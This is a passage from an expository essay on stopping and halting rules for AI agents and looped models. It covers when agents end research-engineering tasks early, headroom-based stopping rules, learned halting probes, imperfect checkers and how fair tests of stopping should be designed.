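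In 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours, the agent itself ended 66% of the runs, typically after a third of the budget. These early endings accounted for 28% of the late flattening in the usual curve of score against budgeted time. The two models that stopped earliest ranked last in points gained per hour of budget, but first and second per hour of actual work. The usual curve therefore understates how fast those two models improve while they are working.

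### Large models that end reliably

One objection is that the problem is disappearing. The strongest models rarely get stuck in repetition, and a stopping rule removed much less from the output of GPT-OSS-20B than from that of the smaller R1-Distill model.

But a model that stops reliably can still stop at the wrong time. The AutoLab agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not the submission had improved their score. The last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for other submissions in the same runs. Zheng and colleagues also looked at runs in which the same model, on the same task and with a similar score at the time of the stop, kept working. Those runs gained another 4.8 points by the deadline. Comparable runs on FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, gained another 7.2.

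This only partly answers the objection. The extra points took hours of work, and whether they were worth it depends on how much an hour costs. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also have successors that may behave differently.

### Budgets large enough for every question

When software grades each attempt and keeps the best, extra time can't lower the score, and a generous budget costs only money. Without such grading, a generous budget can also reduce accuracy through harmful overthinking. Even in the agents' runs, returning the last attempt instead of the best would have lowered the score by about eight points. A larger fixed budget can also make training less predictable. When Kuo and colleagues raised the number of training loops from 10 to 20, average accuracy on long additions rose, but results also varied more between training runs.

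A better stopping rule can also achieve higher scores in the same amount of time. Zheng and colleagues replayed the recorded runs under other stopping rules. One rule used headroom, the distance between a run's best score and the level that other models reached on the task. Using half the budget on average, it beat the best simple alternatives by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. A version based on how long a run had gone without improving achieved less than half of that gain. After a long stretch without improvement, the next improvement was less likely to come soon but was no smaller when it came, much as in the late-gain example.

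This is a good reply for benchmarks that many models have attempted. It is weaker for a new question, because nobody knows the headroom.

### Computation that settles by itself

Halting remains a problem even for a network that keeps its answer once it has found it, as Bansal and colleagues' maze solvers do. Such a network can still stop too early, and a variable-length output still needs an end. A settled answer may also be wrong, as in the looped models that copied long strings poorly but consistently.

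The harder part of this objection is that testing whether the model has settled may be enough. Pagadala's trained probe had no clear advantage over an untrained convergence test, though it saved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the computation than six other untrained measures, including confidence and movement of the hidden state. So the reply doesn't show that learning is necessary for short answers from looped models. It is stronger for problems where an answer can stay the same for a long time before it improves.

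### External checkers

A program that verifies a proof or a completed Sudoku can end a search as soon as a correct answer appears, but most checkers are less exact. Hariri and colleagues point out that an incomplete checker can let through more wrong answers as the number of attempts grows. If it passes 1% of wrong answers and every attempt is wrong, the chance that at least one passes is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Checking also takes computation, and some methods compare every pair of candidates, so doubling the attempts roughly quadruples the comparisons.

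Even a reliable score doesn't determine when to give up. The AutoLab agents could read a score for their work, yet they stopped while similar runs were improving. A score measures the work so far, but the decision to continue depends on what more time would add. The objection therefore holds when an exact checker is used to accept a finished answer, but not when an agent has to decide whether to abandon an unfinished one.

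### The lack of a general solution

Turing proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Any system that chooses its own computations faces a related difficulty. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that choosing computations optimally is harder than solving the original problem, and that optimising the choice would require another layer of reasoning. It adds that a limited amount of reasoning about which computations to perform can still be worthwhile.

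The problem is more manageable when each step has a cost, because the best stopping rule never has to determine whether a search would succeed if it ran forever. *Selecting Computations* proves that this rule stops with probability one, and that its average number of steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. With an accuracy of 0.70 and a cost of 0.05 per step, perfect information could add at most 0.30, so the best rule takes at most six steps on average.

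That is enough to answer the claim that no useful rule can exist. But the theorem describes the best rule when the probabilities are known, and a real system has to estimate them. A rule tuned on familiar questions may also fail on new ones. Pagadala's probe, for example, lost more accuracy than permitted on one of two unfamiliar sets.

### What a fair test would contain

A test of learned stopping should use problems longer than any in training. For looped models, it should also require more loops than training used, because, as Le and colleagues point out, improvement within the trained range doesn't demonstrate extrapolation. The main score should measure accuracy when the model uses its own stopping rule, with no length oracle. Accuracy with the oracle can be reported alongside it as a diagnostic. *PAR* reports both at sixteen times the training length. The test should also cover several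 training runs, because accuracy in *PAR* had a standard deviation of 16 points across six runs.

Measurements of a halting rule's computation should include every trial answer, checker call and probe. Counting the computation used by Pagadala's probe reduced its estimated saving from 15.7% to 12.5% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Tests should also measure running time in the setting where people will use the model. Sharma and Vu timed their halting rule while the model scored existing text, and they note that generating text would involve delays they did not measure.

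A single accuracy figure hides the direction of the errors. Let $T$ be the step where the model stops, and let $z_t$ be 1 if its answer at step $t$ would be right and 0 if not. The two error rates are

$$\text{early} = P(z_T = 0,\ z_t = 1 \text{ for some } t > T),$$

$$\text{late} = P(z_T = 0,\ z_t = 1 \text{ for some } t < T).$$

To measure early errors, a tester has to let the model continue after its chosen stop. The tester could exclude lucky guesses by counting only answers that stay right for several steps. Suppose two rules are both 80% accurate, but one has 15% early errors and 2% late ones, and the other has the reverse. Making both rules wait longer would probably help the first and harm the second. For correct answers, the tester also needs to count the steps taken after the answer had settled, because neither error rate includes this waste.

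Finally, the test has to be large enough to detect a small loss. Pagadala calculated in advance that with 1,000 questions, even a rule that lost no accuracy would probably have an upper confidence bound on its loss above one percentage point. On the 3,000 OpenBookQA questions, the probe's measured loss was 0.17 points, with an upper bound of 0.53.
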